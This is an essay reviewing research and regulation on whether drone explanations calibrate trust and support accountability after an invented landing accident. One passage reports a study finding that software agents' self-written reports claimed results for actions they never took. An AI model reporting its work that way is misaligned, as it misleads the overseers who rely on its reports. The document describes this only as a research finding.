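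In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people five recordings of drones searching for a missing person, each about 90 seconds long. The drones' software announced what the drones were doing and why, for example that one was flying lower and slower because of mist. Seventy-eight crowd workers with no drone expertise watched one recording each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

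When two drones reacted to different events at the same time, 64% of the crowd workers followed both events with short explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Each recording had about 16 viewers, so the difference is only two or three people and is weak evidence by itself. It does fit the viewers' most common written complaint, which was that things happened too fast.

Viewers also checked less when there were two events instead of one. With one event, more than 80% looked at the drone's video to verify its claim, or wanted to. With two, only about 20% looked at both videos. Explanations can therefore draw people's attention away from the evidence they need to check them.

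In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experienced viewers accepted that a person was there. The crowd workers who watched this mission answered 23% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which the drone was right about the mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations made over-reliance worse, but their results don't establish this because every group got explanations. A box on the screen labelled "person" might be just as persuasive without a sentence next to it. The explanation may also have been faithful, since the drone did track the object because its detector had classified it as a person, but viewers needed to know whether the detector was right.

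A request for help worked better. When a drone had a mechanical failure, the screen showed a blinking message that a human needed to take control, and six of the seven experienced viewers noticed it and said they would have taken over. That is encouraging for supervised flights, but in the invented accident the message would never have reached the overseer.

Explanations may also come too late to help much. In the mountain supply project Stefik and colleagues reported in 2021, people had to choose the better of two imperfect AI-controlled drones for each mission. Explanations they received after choosing had "only a small effect" in teaching them to choose well on their own. Stefik and colleagues thought explanations before the decision would be more useful for such complicated choices. An operator could get explanations beforehand when assigning drones to routes, but not when a drone picks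 a landing site with nobody watching.

### Firefighters in the field

Recordings leave out smoke, noise and tiredness. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) reports on two exercises in Switzerland in autumn 2022, one with a building fire and one with a forest fire. The exercises involved 67 volunteer firefighters, 22 bystanders and six people who played victims. The researchers interviewed 50 of the participants afterwards.

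Firefighters liked the drones' spotlights, which marked where victims were and stayed visible until someone got there. They had more trouble with spoken instructions and on-screen messages, which could give them more to deal with at busy moments. In the building fire, the officer receiving the drones' messages found it hard to pick out the important ones. The researchers added a priority list for the forest fire, and firefighters there approved of a pop-up that appeared when a drone found a victim.

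Some firefighters worried about relying too much on the drones. One imagined colleagues thinking "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything" and not searching again themselves. Others wanted to combine the drones' information with things they could check. A commander said he would never take a drone on a real mission before practising with it about ten times, because he needed to learn its limits. Such practice could teach operators how much to trust a drone without any explanation, provided the drone sometimes fails in training the way it would at a fire.

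Explanations probably didn't lead participants to trust the drones rightly in these exercises, because hidden human pilots were flying the "autonomous" drones. This is a common and sensible way to test a design safely. But participants formed their opinions of autonomy by watching people fly, so we can't tell from their trust whether they would recognise a real detector's mistakes.

Firefighters in Thailand often preferred updates from a drone pilot to automated alerts, according to *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, a 2025 position paper by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues. When an alert was ambiguous, the team asked the pilot to confirm it before acting. This may reflect well-calibrated trust rather than a lack of trust, since a pilot can look at the video again and answer questions. But firefighters can only check alerts this way if the flight has a pilot.

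### What makes the public accept drones

Most people will never supervise a drone or read its logs. They will hear it overhead and decide whether they mind.

European surveys have found fairly similar public concerns about drones. The Civil Protection Knowledge Network describes a review of 34 European studies from 2015 to 2025, combined with nine expert interviews. People were most willing to accept drones with a clear public benefit, such as emergency response or medical deliveries, and more sceptical of commercial and recreational flights, especially in densely populated areas. Their main worries were privacy, safety, noise, criminal misuse and surveillance. State Aviation Journal's *Drone Survey Results* covers more than 8,000 people surveyed in six northern European cities. They also ranked emergency and medical uses as the most acceptable. They cared most about safety and noise, particularly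 near homes, and explaining why a drone chose a route would not reduce its noise.

Few surveys ask specifically about unsupervised flight. *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence* (Cheung and Ho, 2026) reports one that did, a 2023 survey of 1,002 people in Singapore. The questionnaire described delivery drones that fly "without human intervention". Cheung and Ho estimated how strongly each of several factors was associated with support for these drones, holding the others constant.

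Perceived benefits had the strongest link, with a coefficient of 0.29, followed by trust in what the authorities say about the drones (0.24) and trust in scientists (0.21). Perceived risk had a small negative link (−0.09). The coefficients for factual knowledge about the drones (0.02) and trust in business leaders were indistinguishable from zero. These are correlations, so people who already liked the idea of delivery drones may have been readier to see benefits and believe the government.

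In the city surveys, people who knew more about drones also trusted and accepted them more. This may not contradict the Singapore result, because knowledge went with support there too until Cheung and Ho controlled for the other factors. People who knew more tended to see more benefits and to find scientists and authorities more credible, which could explain the whole link.

These findings don't rule out that a good explanation could change people's minds. The knowledge quiz covered matters such as whether drones deliver pizzas, not how a drone decides where to land. Another question was whether Singaporean law makes clear who is responsible after an accident, and the correct answer was that it doesn't.

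*Explainable AI and trust*, another study from the same project, deals more directly with explanation. It looked at public support for autonomous passenger drones, and Cheung and Ho found that people who thought of AI as explainable also trusted AI more. However, the study measured an impression that people had formed before any contact with the system, partly from the news. None of them had seen an explanation. A company could probably create the same impression with an advertisement.

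Cheung and Ho (2024) wrote in a blog post that explainable AI could do much to reduce "unwarranted concerns" about passenger drones. It might, but the person on the playing field was right to be concerned, and an explanation that calibrated trust would have to increase that concern.

People may judge better how far to trust drones by watching what they do than by hearing about them. In *Remotely seeing is believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) showed about 80 people videos of autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, performing well or badly. The videos changed how far people trusted the systems, even without an explanation of how the systems worked. Participants could see one another's reactions while they watched, so some of them may have followed the group. The result also suggests that a company could mislead the public by choosing which videos to publish. A company would find it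 harder to be selective with figures on how many flights ended in an injury, and people could use those figures to decide how far to trust drones.

### Signals for people on the ground

A bystander mostly needs to know what the drone will do next. *Unpacking the message* (Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to show this. In the study, 150 people in the United States watched simulated videos of a drone delivering a parcel in a park. The drone had arrows on a display, blinking lights, a landing circle projected on the ground, or no signal.

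All three signals raised people's trust ratings and made the drone seem more predictable. The effect on trust was very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.39 (researchers often call 0.14 large). Part of the effect comes from the questions' wording. They asked whether people trusted "the cues" to inform them of the drone's actions, and the version without signals offered little to trust.

Signals also made people willing to cross the landing spot earlier. The share who would cross before the drone dropped off its parcel was largest with the projected circle. Their confidence may have been justified, since the circle marked a safety zone and the drone in the videos always did what it signalled. We don't know whether people would also have walked under a drone that gave a misleading signal, because the experiment didn't test this.

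*Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026) found a weaker effect. Drones helped pedestrians cross a road using either a projection on the ground or a screen on the drone. Trust was highest with the projection, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Bystanders in the Swiss exercises wanted information about the fire, as well as signals, so that they could plan their next steps. One commander, however, preferred to tell crowds as little as possible to avoid panic. Bystanders also wanted fire service markings or blue lights on the drone, because they didn't automatically assume that the fire service had sent it, and knowing who had sent it helped them decide whether to follow its instructions.

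None of these studies tested whether telling bystanders *why* a drone's software made a decision improves their trust or judgement. The signals indicated what the drone was doing, and bystanders who asked for more information didn't get it.

### Explaining an accident afterwards

Research on other robots suggests that an explanation could help the operator regain the neighbourhood's trust after the accident on the playing field. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations restored some trust after a robot failed, and specific explanations worked better than generic ones. It also reports that when a robot promised to do better and then failed again, people trusted it less than if it had not responded to its failure, so such promises are a risk for companies.

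The explanation that restores the most trust may not be the most useful one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot deviated from a person's instructions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside causes and least when it admitted a failure of integrity.

The operator in the invented accident could truthfully say that the battery had failed and the link had dropped. It could also truthfully say that the detector does badly with people lying on grass, or that somebody had given too little weight to the risk of landing on people. If Bai and Chen's result carries over to drones, the first explanation would win back more trust. But the neighbours would then trust a fleet that still had the same detector and weights.

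The closest study on uncrewed aircraft, *Before crisis* by Mehta, Tam and colleagues, tested how media reports of a near-miss, and an organisation's later attempts to repair trust, affect trust in the organisation and in the whole industry. That is a public relations question, but an investigator or aviation authority needs to know whether an explanation helps people judge which drones are still safe to fly. None of the drone studies described here tested this.

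This gap matters because nearly all the drone experiments gave participants a drone to supervise, a choice to make or a signal to follow, so they could act on an explanation in time to affect the flight. When nobody watches a flight, people receive the explanation only afterwards. The intrusion-alert experiment is the closest to this situation because its participants checked verdicts after the event, but they had the underlying data and an interface built for the purpose.

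People who review a system's actions afterwards may get much less information. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that reports software agents wrote about their own work mentioned only about 9% of the actions the agents had taken. A good summary leaves out most routine steps, so this figure alone doesn't show that the reports were poor. However, most of the unsupported claims checked by hand were results that the agents reported without taking the action that would have produced them.

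Researchers could test the missing case fairly cheaply by simulating drone accidents with known causes. One group of investigators would get only the flight logs, a second would get the logs and an accurate explanation, and a third would get the logs and a fluent explanation that names the wrong cause. Each group would decide which of the remaining drones to ground. If the third group grounded the wrong drones more often than the group with only the logs, the explanation would have done harm, even if the investigators said they trusted it.

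## Do explanations give accountability or only the appearance of it?

An explanation could help investigators to ground the right drones and still leave nobody answering for the injury. People who want drones to explain themselves often expect one explanation to do both. They rarely write out the reasoning, but it seems to be this:

1. Anyone who answers for an act has to give the reasons for it.
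2. When nobody supervises a flight, the reasons for what the drone did are in the drone.
3. So nobody can answer for the flight unless the drone can explain itself.

In this argument, "reasons" can mean justifications, such as "the drone would otherwise have fallen onto a busy road", or causes, such as "the detector gave the playing field a score of 0.07". Someone who answers for an injury owes a justification, but engineers who examine a drone mostly find causes. The argument works only if causes are enough to answer for the injury, or if the drone also contains the justification.

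### The case for explanation

The most careful defence of explanations is *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists mostly at Harvard. The paper defines an explanation as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. An explanation should let people work out the main factors, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases turned out differently.

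They don't think every decision needs an explanation, because explanations take time and effort. A gambler who wins at roulette doesn't have to explain the bet to the casino. They think society demands an explanation when a decision affected someone else, it would be useful to know about a mistake, and there is reason to suspect one. The landing on the playing field easily meets these conditions. It hurt someone, the victim could claim compensation and engineers could fix the software if there was a mistake, and landing on a person suggests that there was one.

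Their main recommendation is that, for now, an AI system should be able to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human. Otherwise people could use their software to avoid accountability. This seems right as far as it goes. If a human pilot had landed on someone, investigators would have asked why, and a company shouldn't owe them less of an explanation because it replaced the pilot with a program.

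Doshi-Velez and colleagues also think such explanations are usually feasible. A court doesn't need to follow every bit through a computer to learn why a system made a decision, just as it doesn't ask about a doctor's neurons to learn why the doctor chose a treatment. Experts can rerun the system with one input changed, without reading the maker's code. They can also measure how often an explanation correctly predicts what the system does in similar cases, so a regulator could require a minimum share of correct predictions.

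Explaining a decision is harder when it is based on camera images. A loan application has a field for income, but an image has only pixels, so developers have to train the system to recognise the concepts that people will ask about. In a lawsuit, the parties often learn which concepts matter only after the decision has been made. If nobody at the drone maker had labelled people as standing or lying down, the system couldn't report whether posture affected the score, and experts would have to test this with new images. Partly for this reason, Doshi-Velez and colleagues want designers to store the data from each decision.

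*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of an autonomous system's agency and of how intentional its behaviour was, for use after it has caused unintended harm. These measures might help to distinguish a drone that headed for someone from one that couldn't avoid them. But nobody suspects the drone in the invented accident of aiming at the victim, and a low score for intention wouldn't help to decide whether the maker had tested the drone's detector properly.

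### Whose reasons are they?

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answering for something, which means giving one's justifying reasons, from deserving blame for it. If someone gives an AI agent an agenda with a gap in it, others can ask that person to justify the agenda, but blame would be unfair if the gap came from ignorance the person couldn't reasonably have been expected to overcome. The paper also requires that the person can express the agenda as reasons, so a closed list of rules or an opaque optimisation target isn't enough.

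By that standard, many of the reasons for the landing are outside the drone. People set the weight on hitting a person at 200, allowed landings on playing fields, and decided that one person could oversee 20 drones. The software stores the weight but not the reason for choosing it. If an authority asks why the weight wasn't 300, which would have sent the drone to the farther field, only a person can answer.

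*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that explain a model's output afterwards. These methods show which inputs influenced the output, but not whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. The paper proposes designing systems from the start so that people can inspect their reasoning. That would help an investigator find the weight of 200 more quickly, but someone would still have to justify that weight.

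Defenders of explanation can fairly reply that people can't justify a decision until they know which decision caused the harm. A network trained on a large set of images produced the score of 0.07, and nobody chose it. Without evidence from the drone, the operator might give an excellent justification for landing nearby when the battery is weak, even though the real problem was the detector.

The people who answer for the flight therefore need information from the drone, but stored images and planner inputs would be enough, because experts could work out the cause from them. The drone doesn't have to produce the explanation itself. Doshi-Velez and colleagues come close to this view, since they treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system and expect that whole industries could specialise in building such systems.

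Letting the drone give the account is also risky. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists mistakenly attributing moral agency to AI systems as a barrier to accountability, and warns that humanlike systems encourage users to treat them as accountable persons. A report that begins "I chose the playing field because" could lead people to argue about the drone's choice when they should be questioning the company.

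### An explanation needs someone who can act on it

Katsiuba and colleagues studied firefighting drones using the framework of Mark Bovens, who calls the person or body that asks the questions a "forum". His examples in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) include courts, parliaments and audit offices.

The operator of the delivery drones could post a thorough account on its website the next morning without giving anyone the right to ask a follow-up question. Bovens doesn't count this as accountability, because information for the general public doesn't necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum. He also thinks the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, so bad publicity can be one of them.

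In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in organisations. A drone company that volunteers a long explanation of every incident may well have the virtue, but it takes an incident the company would rather not explain to show whether the mechanism exists.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a similar point about transparency in *Seeing without knowing*. They criticise equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. The person on the playing field could receive the detector's complete code and still not understand the mistake or be able to stop tomorrow's flights. An engineer at a rival company might understand the mistake but couldn't stop the flights either.

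Other authors ask who receives the information. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) applies this to operators. A dashboard that displays confidence scores and reasons may satisfy a formal requirement for explainability without giving operators a real way to check or correct the classification.

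But a forum without an explanation isn't much use either. The aviation authority could summon the operator, be told only that "the software decided", and have nothing to ask next. Bovens's own definition of accountability supports defenders of explanation on this point, because it includes explaining and justifying. Doshi-Velez and colleagues claim only that explanation is one tool among several for holding AI systems accountable. The objection is stronger against a company or regulator that treats an explainable drone as an accountable one.

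### The company can choose which true explanation to give

Even a forum with real powers can be misled if the company under investigation supplies the explanation. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues studied this problem in *Fairwashing* (2019). Fairwashing means choosing an explanation that makes a model look fair when it may not be. Their program, LaundryML, searches for simple lists of rules that closely imitate an opaque model and also look fair.

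After a drone accident, a company would care more about blame than about fairness. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) gives an example of what it calls "blame avoidance", in which a maker or operator of autonomous vehicles could present an explanation that points to outside factors or human error to divert attention from a design flaw. The explanation can be technically correct, because the company can choose among several true ones.

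*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a large platform "just has to appear fair, transparent and accountable", since it cares about these qualities because of regulation and public image.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues studied whether an outside auditor could catch a provider cherry-picking explanations (*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026). They count a counterfactual explanation as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the standard the provider really uses, for example because it changes fewer facts. But a provider can look at all the explanations first, then announce a standard that favours the one it likes.

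This would be easy to do in the invented accident. Suppose the drone's maker promises to report the smallest change that would have sent the drone to the farther field. There are two candidates among the planner's estimates:

| Estimate | Actual value | Value needed | Change in percentage points | Change relative to actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person is on the playing field | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2 | 29% |
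| Chance of not reaching the farther field | 0.15 | 0.11 | 4 | 27% |

The maker has to report on its detector if it measures change in percentage points, but it can report on the battery instead if it measures relative change. Both measures are reasonable, and an investigator who saw only the battery report would have no obvious reason to object.

Hinns and colleagues tried something similar with a standard data set on people's incomes. Their imaginary provider wanted to avoid any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status, and gave the auditor a full description of its supposed procedure. The auditor needed only ten cases to catch the provider when it claimed to prefer explanations close to the original case. When it claimed to prefer explanations that changed few facts, the auditor saw nothing suspicious in the first ten cases and found eight suspicious ones only after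 checking 100, while an accident investigator may have only one case to check.

Cherry-picking is even harder to detect because many programs that search for counterfactuals give different results each time they run. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs that avoided the sensitive facts scored better on average than the runs that could use any fact.

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that explanations are ambiguous enough for a provider to devise ones that nobody can contest. The problem arises when the provider and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Engineers at one company, by contrast, all want to find the fault, so they can use several different explanations of the same landing as leads.

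Defenders can answer that auditors are getting better at catching false explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues, in which a rigged model produces harmless-looking explanations. A quality measure called AXE always scored the correct explanations better than the manipulated ones. AXE is useful against fabricated explanations, but it probably wouldn't help against the report on the battery, because that report is true.

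A better answer is to take the choice away from the company. Goethals and colleagues call for independent auditors and for agreement on which explanation method to use in which situation. Hinns and colleagues also favour standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. An aviation authority could fix the method before any accident and require the company to provide every counterfactual for the planner's estimates and weights. Producing them would take almost no work for a planner this simple.

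The detector is more difficult. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that fairwashing remains possible as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. So the investigator should get the detector itself, not just the maker's explanation of it.

### Predictability, testing and permission

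Some critics think people usually need other things more than they need explanations, even honest ones. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations have "zero value" while a system operates without human oversight, since nobody is there to read them. Wood sees little more value in explanations before deployment, because nobody can list everything the system might encounter, from every angle and in every light. Wood does think explanations help engineers develop a system and find out why it went wrong.

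According to Wood, the people who deploy a system mainly need to predict what it will do, and they learn this by training with it. Wood compares an opaque AI system to a military dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but can tell better than an animal psychologist when it is likely to misbehave. It is also reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. Wood worries that explainability could become a formality, leading organisations to put people with little training in charge of systems they barely know.

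A handler can answer for a dog without being able to inspect its mind, but the comparison fits delivery drones less well. The handler knows one dog, while the overseer watches 20 drones on a screen, and a software update could change how all of them behave overnight. Unlike dogs, drones can also share a fault, so if one drone's detector misses a person lying on grass, every drone with the same detector may do so too. Somebody then has to find the cause, which is the use of explanations that Wood accepts.

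Bolck and colleagues want drone test facilities to be treated as core scientific instruments that produce evidence under realistic and safety-critical conditions. Such evidence can replace explanation for some purposes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of an autonomous landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. An authority could reasonably approve it without an explanation of any single landing.

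However, they add that overall statistics can't show who is to blame for a particular decision. Suppose a fleet injures one person in two million landings and human pilots injure three in the same number. The authority has good reason to let the fleet fly. But the injured person still can't tell from the statistics whether the maker ignored a known fault, because they would be the same either way.

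Eding Yi's article for the World Economic Forum starts with permission instead. Yi proposes five conditions for automated decisions in flight:

- Authority: does the system have permission to make this decision?
- Assurance: what evidence supports confidence in its performance?
- Auditability: can people reconstruct the decision afterwards?
- Adaptability: is the permission still valid if the weather, the data or the software changes?
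- Answerability: who can explain, correct and respond?

A written permission would identify whoever approved landings on playing fields, so an authority would know whom to question, but it wouldn't show whether the drone followed it. Yi also wants systems to record what information they received, what alternatives they considered and why they selected one, so this proposal also needs explanations.

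### The responsibility gap

In the cases so far, somebody made a mistake. Suppose instead that everyone was careful. The maker tested the detector on a million images, including thousands of people lying on grass, and the operator maintained the batteries. The detector failed because sunlight hit a silver picnic blanket at an unusual angle. Nobody foresaw this or could have intervened in time.

Andreas Matthias named this kind of problem in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. He argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can in principle no longer predict what the machines will do, so it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The philosopher Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous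 weapons.

Matthias was too pessimistic about liability, because strict liability doesn't depend on foresight. Moral responsibility is harder to assign. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci split the problem into four gaps, which Longo summarises. An accident may leave nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to others, or no public body that explains it to citizens. Perhaps nobody had enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm, which is the fourth gap.

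An explanation that identified the silver blanket would let the maker explain the failure to others. If the aviation authority published it, citizens could read it too. But it wouldn't identify anyone to blame. It would help show that the maker had been careful, which is fair if it's true.

In the original accident, the same kind of explanation could move the blame to the people who designed the tests. If none of the test images showed a person lying down, a careful engineer could have foreseen the failure. In that case someone was responsible all along, and people just didn't know yet whom to question.

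An explanation can also prevent a gap in responsibility the next time. Once the maker knows from an investigator's report that the detector has a problem with silver blankets, it can't leave the detector unchanged and then claim that nobody could have foreseen a second injury. This may be the most useful thing an explanation does for moral responsibility, though it does nothing for the first victim.

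*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system for tracing the causes of harm through the recorded conduct of several AI systems. It audits the harmful event rather than the AI systems in general, and is meant to supply the evidence people need to assign blame and give a public account. If no person was culpable, this evidence cannot identify one.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further than Matthias and proves that, under certain formal conditions, accountability is impossible in groups of people and AI agents. A delivery drone with a simple planner and an identifiable operator may well not meet those conditions, in which case the theorem would not apply.

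Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. The simplest argument is that people chose to fly the drone. Someone at the company launched the service knowing that detectors sometimes fail, so a human decision led to the injury even if nobody foresaw the blanket. In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Maximilian Kiener argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, because many agents are responsible for the harm an AI system causes. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the supposed gap to one of two older problems: how to divide responsibility among many people, or whether a group can be responsible as a whole.

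Philosophers have long discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. Most people wouldn't blame the driver, but they would be disturbed if the driver felt no need to say anything to the parents. Kiener (2025) calls this the Lorry Driver Paradox and defends "strict moral answerability" as the solution, meaning that the driver owes the parents an answer despite not being at fault. If the same is true of companies, the operator owes the person with the silver blanket an answer even though it did nothing wrong.

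Deciding to deploy a drone seems to make people answerable, but that decision alone doesn't make them blameworthy. If it did, every driver in an unavoidable accident would deserve blame for having started the car. So Matthias can be right that sometimes nobody deserves blame, even if his critics are right that somebody still has to answer for what happened.

Having many responsible people is also a problem, because each can blame someone else. In Longo's list of excuses, the designers say they built only an early framework, quality assurance says the system met its requirements, management says it relied on expert advice, and the operators say the system acted autonomously. An accurate explanation can weaken some of these excuses. If a replay shows that the detector missed a person in plain view, quality assurance has to explain why the requirements allowed it. But the others can keep blaming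 each other until a law or contract names an organisation that must answer first. Without such a law or contract, people may well blame the overseer, who had no link to the drone.

### Three responses to the same accident

Accountability after the landing on the playing field should ensure that someone answers questions about it, someone corrects the fault, an authority can sanction anyone who did wrong, and the victim gets compensation. The table compares three ways to respond to the original accident, each used alone.

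| Response | Answering | Correcting | Sanctioning | Compensating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator publishes a fluent account and gives outsiders no access | In part, since nobody can question the account | Only if the company wants to | Only through bad publicity | No |
| An independent investigator gets the raw records | Yes, if the companies must answer questions and the investigator publishes the findings | Yes, if someone acts on the findings | No, but the findings may help an authority | No, but the findings may support a claim |
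| The owner pays under strict liability and nobody gives an account | No | Weakly, through cost | Weakly, through cost | Yes |

The fluent account might read: "After a battery fault and a loss of signal, the aircraft selected the nearest area that it had identified as clear." Every word is true, but a neighbour would probably conclude that the battery was to blame and that the drone had done its best. Nobody outside the company could learn that the detector had missed a person in daylight. The account could even make a correction less likely, if the authority accepted it and closed the case.

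With the raw records, an investigator could test how often the detector makes this mistake and check the operator's story about the battery. This is the best of the three responses for correcting the fault, and it works even if the drone can't explain itself. But it depends on what the recorder kept and on whether the investigator has the skill and time to use it, and somebody else would have to impose any sanctions.

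Strict liability is the best response for a victim who needs money soon, but it may not get the detector fixed. Suppose each injury costs the company £400,000, a better detector would cost £3 million, and the company expects five more injuries before it retires the fleet. The five injuries would cost £2 million, so a company that considered only money would keep the old detector. Large enough payments would make the better detector cheaper than the injuries, but they may not help if the company that pays isn't the one that makes the detector.

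Strict liability and open records work well together. The victim can be paid without waiting for the investigation, whether or not it finds anyone at fault. If it finds a culpable mistake, an authority with the power to fine the company or suspend its flights can use the findings. The injured person would probably still want an explanation in plain words. The investigator is better placed to write it than the operator, because the investigator has seen the records and has nothing to lose if the detector was at fault.

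## What do civil aviation regulators and lawmakers require?

An investigator can write that account only from records that a company chose or was required to keep. The most detailed official guidance on what to keep and what to explain is EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It tells companies what EASA will probably expect when they apply for approval. It isn't law, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. But EASA is now writing formal rules, and its plan for them, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, names the concept paper as their basis.

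### Who should get which explanation

EASA thinks every safety-related AI system should be explainable, and distinguishes two kinds by audience. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots or air traffic controllers, while the system is working. Development and post-operations explainability is for the people who examine the system before or after a flight, including engineers, certifiers and safety investigators.

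EASA proposes five criteria for explanations to end users: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the kind of system these criteria suit, a cockpit assistant that helps airline crews compare options and notice uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the crew can trace the software's reasoning and the pilot still decides. The crew can therefore question a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it. In the invented accident, the only end user was overseeing 20 drones and had no link to the drone involved.

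EASA expects people to lose track of the logic behind decisions as they hand more of them to software, and it wants explanations to make up for this. Its note on trust lists explainability as only one of many contributors, alongside the user's experience, the maturity of the system and the predictability of its decisions. EASA adds that an explanation that warns of a malfunction won't raise the user's trust.

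That is true, but such a warning may be the most useful explanation an overseer gets. EASA wrote mostly about how explanations build trust, so a company that followed the note literally could judge an explanation by whether it made staff trust the drone more. In the experiment on intrusion alerts, explanations led people to accept more of the detector's correct verdicts but didn't make them better at rejecting the wrong ones. A company should therefore test whether its explanations help staff notice when the system is wrong.

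### What a company should build into the system

EASA sets nine objectives for development and post-operations explainability (EXP-01 to EXP-09), which apply to the applicant, the company seeking approval. The applicant should list the people other than end users who need explanations and work out what they need (EXP-01 and EXP-02). It should also identify and document methods that meet those needs (EXP-03). For networks that process images, EASA's examples include saliency maps and local approximations (LIME is one of the latter). EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects research to produce better methods.

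As worded, EXP-03 doesn't require the company to show that its explanation method is faithful. The company could document a saliency map that barely changes when someone randomises the network's weights. An authority could easily close this gap by asking for the results of a randomisation test along with the map.

The next five objectives concern confidence and limits. The table applies them to the landing on the playing field, with invented thresholds.

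| Objective | What the system should do | Possible result in the accident |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how confident it is in its output | The detector gives a 93% chance that the site is clear |
| EXP-05 | Check that its inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD) | Pass: height, light and image sharpness are within the tested limits |
| EXP-06 | Check that its outputs are within the expected performance limits | Pass: the score is ordinary for a landing site |
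| EXP-07 | Check that its confidence is within the level set for operation | Pass: the minimum is 90% |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of these checks | The log shows three passes |

The drone could therefore meet all five objectives and still land on someone. The checks compare the flight with limits the maker chose, so they can't detect badly chosen limits.

EXP-05 is the check most likely to have caught the problem. It covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution, meaning how often different kinds of input occur. Suppose 5% of the maker's training images had a low sun, but 30% of the images from November flights do. Each image might be within range, but the detector would often be working in conditions that were rare in its training. A single image can show whether the light was too dim, but the maker could discover a shift in the distribution only by comparing data from many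 flights.

The result of the check also depends on how the maker describes the ODD. Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on a delivery pad as a use of AI on drones. A delivery pad is a prepared surface, which a maker can photograph in every season. If the ODD said "delivery pads", the playing field would be outside it and the check should fail, but the check would pass if the ODD said "flat open ground".

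The company would have to decide in advance what the drone should do when every reachable site is outside its operational design domain (ODD). Even a failed check wouldn't determine what the drone does next, because the farther field isn't a delivery pad either and the battery would still be running out.

### What the recorder has to keep

In EXP-09, EASA asks for the means to record and retrieve the data "necessary to explain, post operations, the behaviour" of the system. EASA doesn't expect the system itself to produce that explanation or record the data, and often prefers a separate recorder. This fits the view that people can answer for a flight if they have good records, whether or not the drone can generate an explanation itself.

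EASA distinguishes three uses of the data. The operator monitors whether its flights are safe, the maker looks for unexpected behaviour across the fleet, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. An ordinary memory card is enough for the operator and the maker. For accident investigation, an airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps its data for a long time without power. The company should also provide a way to find the memory after a crash and tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse.

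The recording should start no later than the AI system does and continue for as long as it operates. It should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs accurately. These requirements are much stricter than the draft standard for an ethical black box, in which camera images are optional. If the system's input is a stream of images, investigators can't reconstruct that input unless the images are recorded.

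Storage needn't be a serious obstacle. Suppose the camera takes 12-megapixel photos and the detector processes 10 a second. Uncompressed, the photos from the 27-second flight to the playing field would take up about 9.7 gigabytes. But many detectors shrink images before analysing them. If this one reduces each photo to 640 by 640 pixels, the smaller copies would take up about 330 megabytes. Experts also need these copies for an exact replay, because compressing the originals could slightly change the detector's score.

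In comments on a draft by JARUS, an international group of drone regulators, the industry group Drone Alliance Europe (2023) asked whether recording the behaviour of "black-box" systems was possible and how much administrative burden it would cause. Recording is clearly possible for a detector that does not change during flight. The burden may come mostly from keeping the files secure, storing them for months and protecting the privacy of everyone the camera filmed.

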